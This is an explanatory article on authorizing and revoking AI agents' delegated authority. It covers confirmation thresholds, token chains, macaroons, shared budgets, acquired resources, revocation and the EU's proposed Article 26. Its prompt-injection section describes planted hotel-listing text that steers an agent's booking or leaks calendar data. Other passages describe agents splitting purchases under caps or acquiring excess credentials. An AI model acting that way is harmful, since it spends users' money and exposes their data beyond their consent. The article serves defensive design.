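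A user can easily approve a single payment, but in AuthBench, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three requests to services and 26 needed at least five. To confirm each request, the user would have to check intermediate values they never specified, such as the balance that Citi returned. Sharma and colleagues say that people can't realistically check a stream of technical requests and will switch on automatic approval. This is plausible, but the researchers did not study any users, so they did not measure how many prompts people tolerate or how many errors people catch.

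The alternative is to ask only when a request crosses a threshold. Ana could let the agent search freely and book any refundable room for up to $300, but have it ask her about any other booking. It would then have to ask about the non-refundable booking for $340, which fails both conditions. However, nobody reviews requests below the threshold. An agent could make several $290 purchases without reaching the $300 limit per purchase, so the system also needs a limit on total spending.

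The content of the question matters as well as its timing. On an ordinary consent screen, the user decides whether the agent may make transfers, whereas with PAuth the user would decide whether to send $301 to a named account. A useful question for Ana would include the hotel, the full price, the cancellation terms and her limit. The software that displays it should take these details from the booking request, because an agent that has misread the price will probably repeat the mistake in its own summary.

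### Misdirection within the limits

An agent can stay within every limit and still serve an attacker's purpose if it follows instructions planted in a web page, an attack called prompt injection. A language model receives both the user's instructions and the contents of web pages as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which text to follow. The attacker needs to control only part of a page, such as a hotel description or a review, and a human visitor may never see the planted instructions.

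For instance, hidden text in a hotel's listing might lead Ana's agent to book that hotel for $295 when better rooms were available for less. The booking would pass every check because the attacker changed the agent's choice without changing its permissions. Ana's agent is also allowed to read her calendar and fill in booking forms. Each action is harmless alone, but a misled agent could combine them to leak private information by copying her appointments into the box for special requests.

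Computer scientists have long called this the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider without authority exploits a program that has it. Sharma and colleagues trace the problem to attaching authority to the program instead of to each operation. Their system, PAuth, gives an attacker fewer opportunities. If the task specifies an amount and a recipient, a service using PAuth will query any change to either. The service can also check a choice that follows from signed data, such as the cheapest room on a list of prices. It cannot calculate which room is the most pleasant, so the agent has to choose, and an attacker can try to influence that choice. PAuth would refer the result to Ana, who would need to know enough about the alternatives to notice a problem.

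Other defences control how information moves through the agent. The paper describes CaMeL, which separates a language model that plans the task from a quarantined one that reads untrusted content, and FIDES, which labels untrusted data so that policies can restrict where it goes. Such rules could keep calendar entries out of a booking form, whatever the agent's scopes. They would help less with choosing a hotel, because that choice has to depend on hotels' own descriptions.

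### Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The agent's provider may also have a reason to influence the choice, for example if a hotel pays the provider a commission. EU lawmakers are considering rules on this. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act*, proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in all member states. Article 26 of the proposal concerns software that makes contracts for consumers.

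The article covers any trader that offers such software to consumers, according to the law firm William Fry's analysis *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026). It applies to both a shop's own assistant and an independent agent that buys from many shops. Dolejš adds in a Czech trade-press report, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, that the definition is separate from the EU AI Act's, so it could also cover simpler shopping tools that follow fixed rules.

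When consumers first use the agent, they would have to choose one of three settings:

- They confirm every contract that the agent proposes.
- They confirm only certain contracts, using criteria they set themselves, such as a maximum price.
- They confirm nothing, and the agent makes contracts alone.

Consumers could change the setting at any time. Dolejš reports that the trader would have to confirm the choice in a durable form, and that any request for approval would first have to state the price and the seller's identity. Consumers would keep their usual rights even under the third setting.

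The second setting is close to what Ana wants, but it makes the agent's provider responsible for enforcing her limit. These settings would not put the limit into the token or require the travel site to check it. If the provider's software misread the price, a booking over her limit could still go through.

Whichever setting the consumer chose, Article 26(4)(b) requires the agent to disclose any payment the provider receives for proposing a contract, or any other conflict of interest involving the seller, and to get the consumer's confirmation. Legal 500 notes that an agent funded by subscriptions could therefore act alone, while one funded by commissions would have to ask each time it proposed a contract involving a conflict. This gives providers a good reason to prefer subscriptions. But if they keep taking commissions on most hotels, their users will have to confirm most bookings and may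 come to approve them without reading.

The conflict rule wouldn't apply to a hotel that plants misleading text without paying the provider, but Article 10 of the proposal might. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Text that only software reads doesn't obviously deceive a consumer, though it could distort what the consumer buys.

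Financial services fall outside Article 26, so an agent that takes out a loan or an insurance policy for someone would apparently not have to offer the three settings. A breach of Article 26 would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover in certain cross-border cases. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

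The proposal also leaves the validity of contracts to national law, as Chargeflow notes. If Ana lived in the EU and her agent ignored her maximum price, the agent's provider might have breached Article 26, but national contract law would still determine whether she owed the hotel $340.

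## Passing authority to other agents

Ana's booking agent has handed the hotel search to a second agent, which needs to see rooms and prices on the travel site but doesn't need to book or pay. If the booking agent shared its bearer token, the search agent could book a room too, and the site's log would show the booking agent's name.

The booking agent should therefore pass on only part of its authority, and the travel site should be able to read the chain of agents behind a request and check every step. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google launched in 2025 for agents to find and instruct one another, doesn't provide this by itself. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis, found that A2A doesn't reveal which user started a task or which agents passed it on. An agent in the middle can also keep the credentials it forwards and reuse them later.

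### Authority that only shrinks

Attenuation is the rule that an agent may narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. If Pₙ is the set of permitted actions after *n* handovers, the rule is:

P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Pₙ

The symbol ⊇ means "contains". For the hotel booking, the sets might be:

| Holder | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| Ana (P₀) | Search, book, pay, cancel, view past trips |
| Booking agent (P₁) | Search; book and pay up to $300 |
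| Search agent (P₂) | Search |

If the search agent brings in a third agent, it can pass on at most the permission to search. It can't pass on permission to book, even though Ana and the booking agent both have it, because booking is not in P₂.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) defines handovers so that each one may remove permitted effects and add conditions, but may not add effects or remove conditions. If Ana insists on a refundable room, every later agent inherits that condition, and an expiry time can only move earlier. Wei and Xiong prove by induction that no agent in such a chain can produce an effect outside the original grant. The proof assumes that every service checks the grant it receives and can interpret all its conditions, and most of the practical difficulty is in meeting that assumption.

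In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), software outside the language model calculates the new agent's narrower set of permissions, so that no agent writes its own. At each handover, the software grants only the permissions that the parent agent holds and the new agent's role also allows. For example, if a booking agent that may search and book hands work to a search agent whose role allows searching and cancelling, the search agent may only search.

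Muruaga's system also passes on a list of forbidden combinations, which can only grow. For example, the list might forbid reading confidential documents and sending external e-mail in the same session. The system gave the expected answer in all 99 test chains, which had two to eight handovers. The complete list also blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks from the InjecAgent benchmark, but when Muruaga removed a single pair, 39.9% succeeded. This last result is more informative about real use, where somebody has to write the list and may forget a pair.

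Narrow permissions don't limit what the booking agent tells the search agent. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to anyone else. The search agent needs Ana's dates, but not the calendar entry that explains why she is travelling.

### Repeated token exchange

With token exchange, the search agent has to go back to an authorization server:

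1. The booking agent sends the search agent the task and a token intended for it.
2. The search agent presents this token to the authorization server and asks for one that works at the travel site, with only the scope "rooms:search".
3. The server authenticates the search agent, applies its policy and issues the new token.
4. The travel site checks the new token and returns the rooms.

The new token can record both agents by placing one "act" field inside another:

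```json
{
  "sub": "ana-4821",
  "aud": "travel-site-bookings",
  "scope": "rooms:search",
  "act": {
    "sub": "search-agent-12",
    "act": { "sub": "booking-agent-07" }
  }
}
```

The outermost "act" identifies the current agent, and those nested inside it identify earlier agents. Under the token exchange standard, the earlier agents are listed only for information and must not affect the travel site's decision. The standard also doesn't require them to sign anything, so the site relies solely on the server's record that the booking agent took part. Muruaga notes that recording a chain doesn't narrow the permissions passed along it. The server could still issue "rooms:book" at step 3 if its policy allowed.

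*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, proposes rules for building and checking actor chains. It gives each task a permanent identifier and offers two kinds of evidence. In a "declared" chain, the authorization server attests to the sequence of agents. In a "verified" chain, each agent also signs its own step, so an auditor has evidence that doesn't depend on the server alone.

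The draft also lets an organisation choose whether the receiving service sees the whole chain, selected agents or only the current one. Prasad and colleagues suggest disclosing the whole chain for an emergency change to critical infrastructure, and only the current agent for processing bank transfers. Hiding the chain protects business relationships, but a service that sees only the current agent can't refuse requests that came through an earlier agent it distrusts. The draft is an individual submission and expires on 17 December 2026.

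The authorization server must be online for every handover. If the search agent belongs to another company with its own server, the two companies must first arrange to accept each other's tokens. Otsuka and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that OAuth handles a single handover well, but that no deployed standard lets a service verify a chain of handovers.

### Macaroons

A macaroon is a token whose permissions any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. In 2014, *Macaroons*, by Birgisson, Politz and colleagues mostly at Google, introduced the design as a safer replacement for web cookies. A holder narrows the permissions by adding caveats, which are conditions that the service must check before it accepts a request.

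The design depends on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can calculate the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. Suppose the travel site has a secret key *K* and issues a macaroon with a random identifier, *id*. The codes form a chain:

- s₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "total ≤ 300 USD")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = search")

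The travel site adds the $300 caveat and gives the booking agent the identifier, the caveat and s₁. The booking agent adds "operation = search", calculates s₂ and sends the search agent the identifier, both caveats and s₂, but not s₁. When the search agent makes a request, the travel site recalculates the chain from *K* and compares the result with s₂. It then checks both caveats against the request.

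If the search agent deleted "operation = search", it would have to supply s₁, which it can't derive from s₂. But it can use s₂ as the key for another caveat to narrow the macaroon further for a third agent.

A caveat can also require proof from another service. The booking agent could add a caveat requiring a fresh statement from Ana's assistant app that she has approved the hotel, and the travel site would refuse the booking without it. The app must then be online as well as the travel site, whereas ordinary caveats need only the travel site to be online.

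One drawback is that only the travel site can check the macaroon. If an airline needed to check it too, the site would have to share *K*, and the airline could then forge macaroons. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge this and outline a public-key variant. The caveats also don't show who added them, so the travel site can check what the search agent may do but not which agents the request passed through.

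### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, proposes a token to which each agent adds a signed block. The Agent Identity Protocol uses public-key signatures, which anyone can check without being able to forge them. Ana's booking would produce this chain:

| Block | Signed by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ana's system | Search and book; up to 30,000 cents; at most three handovers; valid for 30 minutes |
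| 1 | Booking agent | Passes searching to the search agent, with a budget of 0 cents, to "find a room for 11 December" |
| 2 (optional) | Search agent | Fingerprint of the result, cost and status |

The travel site checks every signature and evaluates all the blocks together. If block 1 raised the budget or extended the expiry time, the check would fail. Each handover must state a purpose, and the token is invalid if the purpose is left empty. The protocol provides few ways to revoke a chain and relies mainly on tokens that expire within an hour.

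No authorization server takes part, but the service may have to fetch an agent's public key. A long-lived agent's identifier points to a web address that hosts the key, while a short-lived agent's identifier is the key itself. The service also needs a reason to trust whoever signed block 0, which in practice would probably be Ana's agent provider.

Prakash objects that macaroons rely on shared keys and that their caveats can't express time limits or budgets. The second objection is weaker and seems mistaken, because Birgisson and colleagues' example contains an expiry time, and a caveat can be any condition that the service can evaluate.

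Prakash measured the protocol on a single Apple computer. Each handover added 340 to 380 bytes to the token. After five handovers, the Rust version of the software checked the token in 0.745 milliseconds. In ten runs in which one agent delegated a task to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the protocol accounted for 2.35 of 2,749 milliseconds on average, or 0.086%. This delay is negligible beside the time the language models take. Prakash did not test an OAuth server for comparison, so the figures don't show how much time the protocol would save.

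Prakash also tested six attacks, repeating each 100 times. The software rejected all 600 attempts, though the repetition makes this closer to six successes than 600. Ordinary signed tokens stopped 400, missing handovers beyond the permitted number and handovers without a stated purpose, both of which break rules that AIP itself adds.

The three designs suit different arrangements:

| | Token exchange | Macaroons | Agent Identity Protocol |
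|---|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow the authority | The authorization server | Any holder | Any holder, by signing a block |
| What must be online at a handover | The authorization server | Nothing | Nothing |
| What the travel site must trust | The authorization server | Its own key, and any service whose proof a caveat demands | The signer of block 0 and the source of the public keys |
| What the travel site learns | The current agent, and earlier ones if the server discloses them | The restrictions, but not who added them | Every agent, its limits and its stated purpose |

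Within one company, token exchange is probably the easiest choice because the authorization server already exists. Macaroons work well when the service that issues the token also checks it, as the travel site does here. Signed chains work best when the agents and services come from several companies, but they show every service who took part and why.

Controls on delegated authority don't help at a service that doesn't check them. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 reachable MCP servers, in which 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication.

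### Different names for the same permission

To decide whether one scope contains another, a program has to know which actions each name covers. Suppose Ana's provider uses "tool:search" for looking at rooms, while the search agent's company uses the same name for a tool that can also hold a room for 24 hours. A program that compared only the names would accept the handover, even though the search agent would gain the power to hold rooms.

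Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, explain that attenuation requires ordering scopes by meaning, and that this order differs between fields. Their system avoids part of the problem by deriving an agent's access from a graph of users, agents and resources. In their example, Bob, who can view a folder, delegates to an agent for an hour. The agent can open the folder only while the delegation is valid and the agent has an active session in the engineering department, to which the folder belongs. The graph's structure determines which access is narrower, because a document lies inside a folder and a folder inside a workspace. This could work well for an employer, but it assumes one central trust domain, which Ana's provider, the travel site and the hotel don't share.

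Restrictions can also disappear when a request passes between organisations. Wei and Xiong show that if a receiving system cannot express a condition and drops it, the system will permit more than the sender intended. If the travel site forwards "book, at most $300, refundable only" to a hotel whose system has no field for refunds, the hotel might accept a non-refundable room for $280, and every signature would still be valid. Wei and Xiong suggest sending a hash of the conditions with each request so that the receiver can detect a missing one, but neither MCP nor A2A has a standard field for this. The hotel example supports their view that the lack of a shared vocabulary is a bigger obstacle than the cryptography.

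### Three agents and one budget

Suppose the booking agent has a $300 limit and asks three agents to look for a bargain, letting each book a room for up to $300. Every handover satisfies attenuation, because no agent receives a higher limit than the booking agent's own. But if all three book a room at that price, they spend $900 in total.

*Global Coherence* (2026) gives a general form of the problem. Two agents share a budget of 10, and each sees that nothing has been spent. Each can validly spend 6, for a total of 12, and more checks won't help because neither agent can see the other's spending. The Agent Identity Protocol has the same gap because its budget only caps each token, and Prakash leaves the running total to the software that operates the agents.

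One remedy is to divide the money in advance. In *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, a child agent's allowance comes out of its parent's budget, so they can't both spend it. An early version accepted negative allowances, which let a parent increase its own budget, but the developers fixed this in the next release. Division is safe but inflexible. If Ana's three agents had $100 each, none of them could book a $250 room.

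The alternative is a shared ledger that reserves money before any agent spends it. Wei and Xiong require the budget check and the reservation to be a single step, so that two agents can't both pass the check before either reserves. If one agent has reserved $250 of Ana's $300, the ledger rejects another agent's request for $280. They also point out that an agent could escape the limit by splitting a job into several tasks, each with a fresh budget, unless the ledger keeps a total for the user.

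Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that a ledger can still fail when a reply goes missing. Suppose an agent sends a $280 booking and receives no answer. After a minute, the ledger marks the booking as failed and releases the money. Another agent books a room for $270, and then the original booking goes through, so Ana has spent $550.

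In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the money stays reserved until authenticated evidence shows whether the payment happened. If none ever arrives, the ledger writes the money off instead of releasing it. This may leave Ana unable to book anything for a while, but for non-refundable rooms that seems better than paying twice. An agent that loses contact with the ledger can spend only money set aside for it beforehand.

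Parallel agents can also combine actions that no single agent would be allowed to combine. Muruaga's guarantee against forbidden combinations holds only if the gateway checks the agents' requests one at a time. Otherwise, one agent could read a confidential document while another sent an e-mail, and neither check would take the other action into account.

### Resources acquired during the task

Attenuation limits authority that exists when the task begins, but an agent can acquire more during the task. Booking a room might give the agent a reservation code that lets anyone who has it change or cancel the stay. Ana authorised the purchase, but she may never have considered who should hold the code.

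*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The payment, order and delivery are all correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. In another example, a task allowed one active worker agent enrols four free ones under different names, which no spending limit would catch. A refund may not solve the problem either, because a purchased credential can keep working after the money is returned.

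Zhu and Wang argue that no check of the transaction alone can be enough. Two purchases can have identical records and still deliver different powers, so a program that sees only the records must treat them alike. They propose adding three steps after the purchase:

1. A broker, which is software outside the agent's control, quarantines whatever the provider delivers. The agent can't use it yet.
2. The broker's software asks the provider what the resource can actually do.
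3. The broker activates the resource only if those powers, together with everything else the task has acquired, fit within the original limits. The agent receives a handle that works through the broker, never the credential itself.

In Ana's case, the broker would keep the reservation code and might let the agent read the booking but not cancel it.

The prototype accepted all 20 legitimate test sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In 18 further cases, agents' tool calls led to requests to start containers (isolated environments for running programs). Both legitimate cases succeeded, and none of the 16 unsafe ones produced an unauthorised request. Zhu and Wang designed these cases themselves, so the results show that the rules work as intended, but they don't measure how often real agents acquire excessive powers.

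The method needs more cooperation from providers than the other designs. Providers must supply reliable evidence of what a resource can do and send the credential to the broker first. Amazon's cloud service already separates permission to launch a server from permission to give that server a particular role, but a small hotel is more likely to e-mail the reservation code straight to Ana. If her agent can read her e-mail, it can get the code without going through the broker.

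## Withdrawing an agent's authority

Suppose the $340 confirmation arrives at 2 p.m. and Ana presses "disconnect" beside the travel site's name in her assistant app. The button may only prevent the app from renewing its token, though Ana probably expects it to end the agent's access and stop its work immediately. The booking agent can keep using its current token, the search agent has its own token, and the hotel still has the booking.

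### What the disconnect button does

An access token often expires within an hour, so the app stays connected only as long as it can use its refresh token to get a new one.

Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, standardised the request for cancelling either token. The standard is better known as RFC 7009, and Ana's click should start the following steps:

1. The app sends its refresh token to the authorization server's revocation address, with proof of the app's identity.
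2. The server checks that it issued the token to this app and then invalidates it.
3. If the server can also cancel access tokens, it should cancel all those based on the same consent. The standard requires servers to support cancelling refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens.
4. The server replies with the code 200, and the app must stop using the token. If the reply is 503, the app must assume that the token still exists, and it may try again later.

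A 200 reply doesn't prove that the server has revoked the token, because the server also sends a 200 when it doesn't recognise the token, for example when an app submits a garbled one.

Some services revoke only refresh tokens. According to ezeep's *Token Revocation*, the printing company's access tokens can't be revoked but expire within an hour. Resend's *Revoke Token* explains that the e-mail service rejects revocation requests labelled as access-token requests. A well-behaved app will discard its access token anyway, but a thief or a malfunctioning agent may keep using it.

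Ana could instead disconnect the app in her account settings at the travel site, which can then cancel the consent directly. This seems safer because it doesn't rely on the app to send the request. An app that only deleted its own copy of the token could show "disconnected" while another copy still worked. The site may also cut off an agent on its own initiative.

An agent's access may need to be revoked for reasons other than a user's request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists several that have no close equivalent when a company revokes a departing employee's access, including a changed prompt or model, corrupted memory and a detected injection.

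### Asking the issuer or trusting the token

Cancelling an access token has no immediate effect if news of the cancellation doesn't reach the travel site. A site that validates signed tokens itself checks the signature and expiry time, and cancelling the token changes neither.

The alternative is introspection, standardised in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015, RFC 7662). The site sends the token to the authorization server, which replies with "active": true or "active": false. The server gives the same "false" for expired, revoked and unknown tokens, so that the reply reveals little about its records.

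A site can save time by storing and reusing a reply that a token is valid, but it will then accept a revoked token until the stored reply expires. PubNub's *Why does revoking access not work immediately* describes storing replies for 60 seconds, so a revoked token may work for up to another minute. Richer leaves the storage period to each service and suggests that highly sensitive services store no replies.

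### Requests made after the click

If an agent makes *v* requests per second and the site accepts each token for *L* seconds, the agent can make at most *v* × *L* requests after the user disconnects it. For example, an agent that makes one request every two seconds can make up to 0.5 × 3,600 = 1,800 more requests if the user disconnects it just after it receives a 60-minute token. With a 5-minute token, the maximum is 0.5 × 300 = 150. If the user disconnects it at a random moment, the averages are half as large, at 900 and 75.

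| How the site checks | Most requests after disconnection | Calls to the authorization server per hour | If the authorization server fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts a 60-minute token | 1,800 | 1 | Work continues for up to an hour |
| Trusts a 5-minute token | 150 | 12 | Work continues for up to 5 minutes |
| Introspection, reusing replies for 60 seconds | 30 | 60 | Work continues for up to a minute |
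| Introspection on every request | None, except one in progress | 1,800 | Work stops at once |

The last two rows count only introspection calls and leave out token renewals.

Shortening a token's lifetime from 60 minutes to 5 means 12 times as many renewals, or about 3,333 per second instead of 278 for a million connected agents. It also makes the agents more dependent on the authorization server. If renewals are evenly spread and each app waits until its token expires to renew it, a 5-minute outage interrupts about one in 12 agents with 60-minute tokens and, by the time it ends, every agent with a 5-minute token.

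Microsoft has tried to avoid this trade-off by having the authorization server notify services of important changes. *Continuous access evaluation* explains that services such as Exchange Online and Teams subscribe to these events, so they can end a session soon after someone disables an account or resets a password. Wong (2025), a Microsoft product manager, wrote that before Azure DevOps adopted this approach, access could continue for up to an hour after an account was disabled.

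Tokens can last longer when a service receives event messages. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) gives a lifetime of up to 28 hours, compared with the normal 60 to 90 minutes. However, an older report, Petri's *Understanding and Exploring Continuous Access Evaluation for Azure Active Directory*, cites Microsoft's warning that messages can be delayed by up to 15 minutes, in which time Ana's agent could make 450 requests. If a message never arrived and nothing else ended the session, the agent could make 50,400 requests before a 28-hour token expired. Long-lived tokens are therefore reasonable only where the service reliably receives the events.

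Another option is to limit a token by number of requests instead of time. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, simulated an agent making 100 requests per time step after its access had been revoked:

| Method | Requests after revocation |
|---|---|
| Token expires after 60 steps | 6,000 |
| Service checks every 23 steps | 2,400 |
| Issuer sends a message that takes 5 steps | 500 |
| Token allows 50 requests | 50 |

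These results match Parakhin's formulas exactly because the simulated agent worked at a constant speed. They confirm the arithmetic but provide little evidence about real services. In a second simulation, with slower agents in a chain, the request limit lost most of its advantage. It allowed 32.3 requests on average, compared with 29.9 for expiry and 14.9 for messages from the issuer.

A request limit also counts searches and bookings the same way. If Ana's agent had 50 requests left, it could use one to make another non-refundable booking. It seems sensible for the travel site to accept a short-lived token for searches but check with the authorization server before accepting any booking. Searches would stay fast because only bookings would need the extra call.

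### Tokens held by other agents

Under RFC 7009, an app can cancel only tokens issued to that app. If the search agent obtained its token under its own registration, Ana's assistant app can't cancel that token directly. If the authorization server recorded that the agent's token and the app's tokens came from the same consent, it may cancel them together, but the standard leaves this to the server's policy.

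Revocation is harder when agents can narrow tokens and pass them on without contacting a server, because there may be no complete list of the tokens in use. South calls revocation along such chains "largely unsolved" and suggests shared event messages and request limits as partial remedies. Macaroons are easier to cancel than most offline tokens because every narrowed copy keeps the original identifier, so the travel site can refuse them all by rejecting that identifier. But this also cuts off agents that Ana wanted to keep.

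*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers two other approaches. One is to make every token expire after about five minutes, so that a revoked agent fails when it next tries to renew its token. The other is to have each token refer to its parent, so that the service can check every earlier token in the chain of delegation. The second approach can detect a revocation sooner, but it requires more checks as the chain grows.

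### Removing one path and keeping the others

Suppose Ana has a planning agent as well as a booking agent, and both use the same search agent. The search agent in turn uses a price agent run by another company:

- Ana → booking agent → search agent → price agent
- Ana → planning agent → search agent → price agent

If Ana withdraws only the booking agent's delegation to the search agent, the search agent should keep working for the planning agent. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly which agents should lose authority. Let *G* be the network of delegations, *e* the delegation withdrawn and *R*(*G*) the set of agents that a valid chain from Ana can reach. The agents that lose authority are:

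*T*(*e*) = *R*(*G*) \ *R*(*G* without *e*)

The symbol \ means "except those in". In this example, *T*(*e*) is empty because the search and price agents can still be reached through the planning agent. If the planning agent had never used the search agent, *T*(*e*) would contain the search and price agents.

Two simpler rules can cancel too much or too little access. Cancelling everything downstream of the withdrawn delegation would disable both agents, although the planning agent still needs them. Cancelling only within one company would let the price agent keep its access even if no second path existed.

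The effects of several withdrawals also have to be calculated together. Removing either the booking agent's path or the planning agent's path alone disables no agents, but removing both should disable the search and price agents. In tests on random networks, software that calculated each withdrawal separately and combined the results missed at least one agent that should have been disabled in 21.25% of cases on average.

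VERA lets a service check whether an agent still has authority without contacting a central server. The company responsible for the delegating agent signs each delegation, and the receiving agent's company signs a list of all the delegations it has accepted. The participating companies also sign a list of all agents with authority, so nobody can leave an agent out unnoticed.

The method assumes that one valid path is enough to authorise an agent, so it would need a different rule if Ana and her employer both had to approve. It also assumes that the service already has the companies' public keys, that companies don't sign contradictory records and that the revocation has arrived. The paper leaves delivery of the revocation to other software and suggests adding the delivery delay to the token lifetime when estimating the risk. With a 5-minute token and a 30-second delay, Ana's agent could make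 165 further requests (0.5 per second for 330 seconds).

Liu, Yu and Jiang ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. They then compared the rules on 1,960 withdrawals of a single delegation. Cancelling everything downstream was right in 35.7% of cases, and cancelling within one company in 49.0%. In 320 cases where a shared agent had another valid path, VERA always preserved the agent and downstream cancellation never did.

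VERA's score of 1,960 out of 1,960 is unsurprising, because the researchers used its formula to define the right answers. The failure rates of the simpler rules are more informative, although they depend on workflows the researchers chose. Some support comes from 28 LangGraph applications by other developers. The researchers extracted 47 networks from these applications, and 31 contained an agent with more than one parent. Most of those networks also contained loops, which VERA can't handle until software separates the repeated steps.

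### Why the task can continue

Cancelling a token blocks one means of access to a service, but it may not stop work that has already been submitted. The travel site might have put a booking in a queue before Ana disconnected, and the program that processes the queue may never check her token again. Zhou and Zhang give similar examples, including a queued message whose approval has since been withdrawn and a retry that repeats an action because the first reply got lost.

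Stopping the agent doesn't reliably stop these actions either. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six agent frameworks with small programs that needed no language model. In all six, at least one set-up let an action finish after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. The usual cause was a tool running on a separate thread, which the cancellation could not interrupt. Three of the Python frameworks stopped cleanly when Khan made the tool interruptible.

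Time limits had a similar weakness. In three frameworks, the action took effect after the program had reported a timeout, although two of these had no time limit for whole runs, so Khan imposed one from outside. The OpenAI Agents SDK avoided the problem by rejecting time limits on tools it couldn't interrupt. The tests show that late actions are possible, but they don't measure how often these happen in normal use.

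Stopping work is harder when several agents are involved. *Airlock (2026)* compares the controls in common frameworks and finds that the Agent2Agent protocol can cancel one task at a time but has no command to cancel them all. The protocol attempts each cancellation, "but success is not guaranteed", and it cannot undo completed work. If Ana's booking agent has started three searches with other agents, someone has to find and cancel each one.

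### A quiet state after revocation

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, ask what would prove that withdrawn authority can no longer cause anything new. They call the required state "root-scoped authorization quiescence". The root is the original grant of authority, which here is Ana's consent. The state has three conditions:

- Every service where the task could have an effect now has a fence, which is a check that rejects further actions under the withdrawn grant.
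- A receipt accounts for each relevant action that a service accepted before its fence was in place.
- Every remaining task, token and message that depended on the grant is closed, or has explicitly moved to another grant that is still valid.

The definition concerns only one grant. For example, a search agent may keep working for Ana's employer if it has separate authority for that work and switches to it. It can't simply relabel Ana's old task as the employer's.

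Zhu and Wang's protocol has six steps:

1. A central ledger retires the current version of the grant. If Ana's consent was version 7, nobody can now issue or extend authority under version 7.
2. Software finds everything that depends on version 7, including tokens, queued jobs, timers and reservations.
3. Each service installs a fence against version 7. Until then, it may still accept actions from agents that already had authority.
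4. The services account for work passing between them. Each handover has its own identifier and must end as accepted, refused or expired.
5. Each service signs a report of its fence, its remaining work and the actions it accepted earlier.
6. A verifier combines the reports and returns "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate".

The fourth step deals with bookings in transit, which are easy to miss. The travel site might report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a booking to the hotel, and the hotel might report an empty incoming queue just before that booking arrives. Both reports would be true, but neither would show the booking.

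The proof that the verifier never wrongly returns "quiescent" depends on nine assumptions. The most demanding are that the system knows every service and channel the task could use, that every service can install a fence, and that each service reports every action it has accepted. The records must also be authentic and survive crashes. Two further assumptions, that services eventually respond and that the remaining work is finite, are needed only to prove that the process will finish. If a hotel provides neither a fence nor a way to check its pending bookings, the verifier should return "indeterminate", however long Ana waits.

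Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with a program that used harmless records in place of real actions. The late action succeeded in both cases where the controller only cancelled the task, and in the one case where the grant was retired without installing a fence. With the grant retired and a fence installed, the service rejected the late action in both cases. It did so again after a restart and when an old process tried to use outdated information.

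All 17 test cases, including these, produced the expected results. A separately written checker confirmed all 17 and rejected 44 altered records. The comparison is good evidence that the fence stops the late action, because the action was already scheduled in every version of the test. But no travel site, payment company or cloud provider took part, so the tests don't show that real services can meet the assumptions.

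Reaching a quiescent state doesn't undo what the agent has already done. An e-mail stays sent, and the hotel can keep Ana's money if the booking is valid and non-refundable. Parakhin adds that an agent retains what it has already read. If it copied Ana's calendar into its memory, cancelling the calendar token won't delete the copy.

### Stopping, cancelling, notifying and reversing

A single "disconnect" button can make four separate acts look like one:

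| Act | Whom Ana contacts | Intended result | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Agent provider | The agent starts no new steps | Working tokens, queued jobs and other agents |
| Cancel its tokens | The authorization server for each service | Services refuse the tokens, at once or when they expire | Accepted bookings, stored card details and copied data |
| Tell the bank | The bank that issued her card | The bank can block the card and record her complaint | The hotel booking and the agent's access to other services |
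| Reverse what it did | The travel site, hotel or recipient | A cancellation, refund or correction | Fees, non-refundable charges and information already disclosed |

Telling the bank can also affect who bears the loss, but it doesn't cancel the agent's token at the travel site. Likewise, the travel site has no reason to tell the bank when Ana disconnects an app.

The order matters because reversing an action is a new action that needs its own authority. Once Ana has cancelled the agent's tokens, the agent can't use them to cancel the hotel booking. She could leave it connected for that purpose, but this makes little sense if she no longer trusts it. It is usually safer to stop the agent, cancel its tokens and then cancel the booking under her own login. If free cancellation ends in ten minutes, though, she should cancel the booking first.

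### Checking that a revocation is complete

Zhu and Wang's conditions suggest a practical check, even for services that don't use their protocol. A revocation is complete when someone can answer yes to all of these questions:

1. Is there a full list of the services, tokens and other agents involved, including API keys and anything the agent acquired, such as a reservation code?
2. Does each authorization server refuse to renew the old tokens or exchange them for new ones?
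3. Has every old access token stopped working? Either the service refuses it, or its expiry time has passed.
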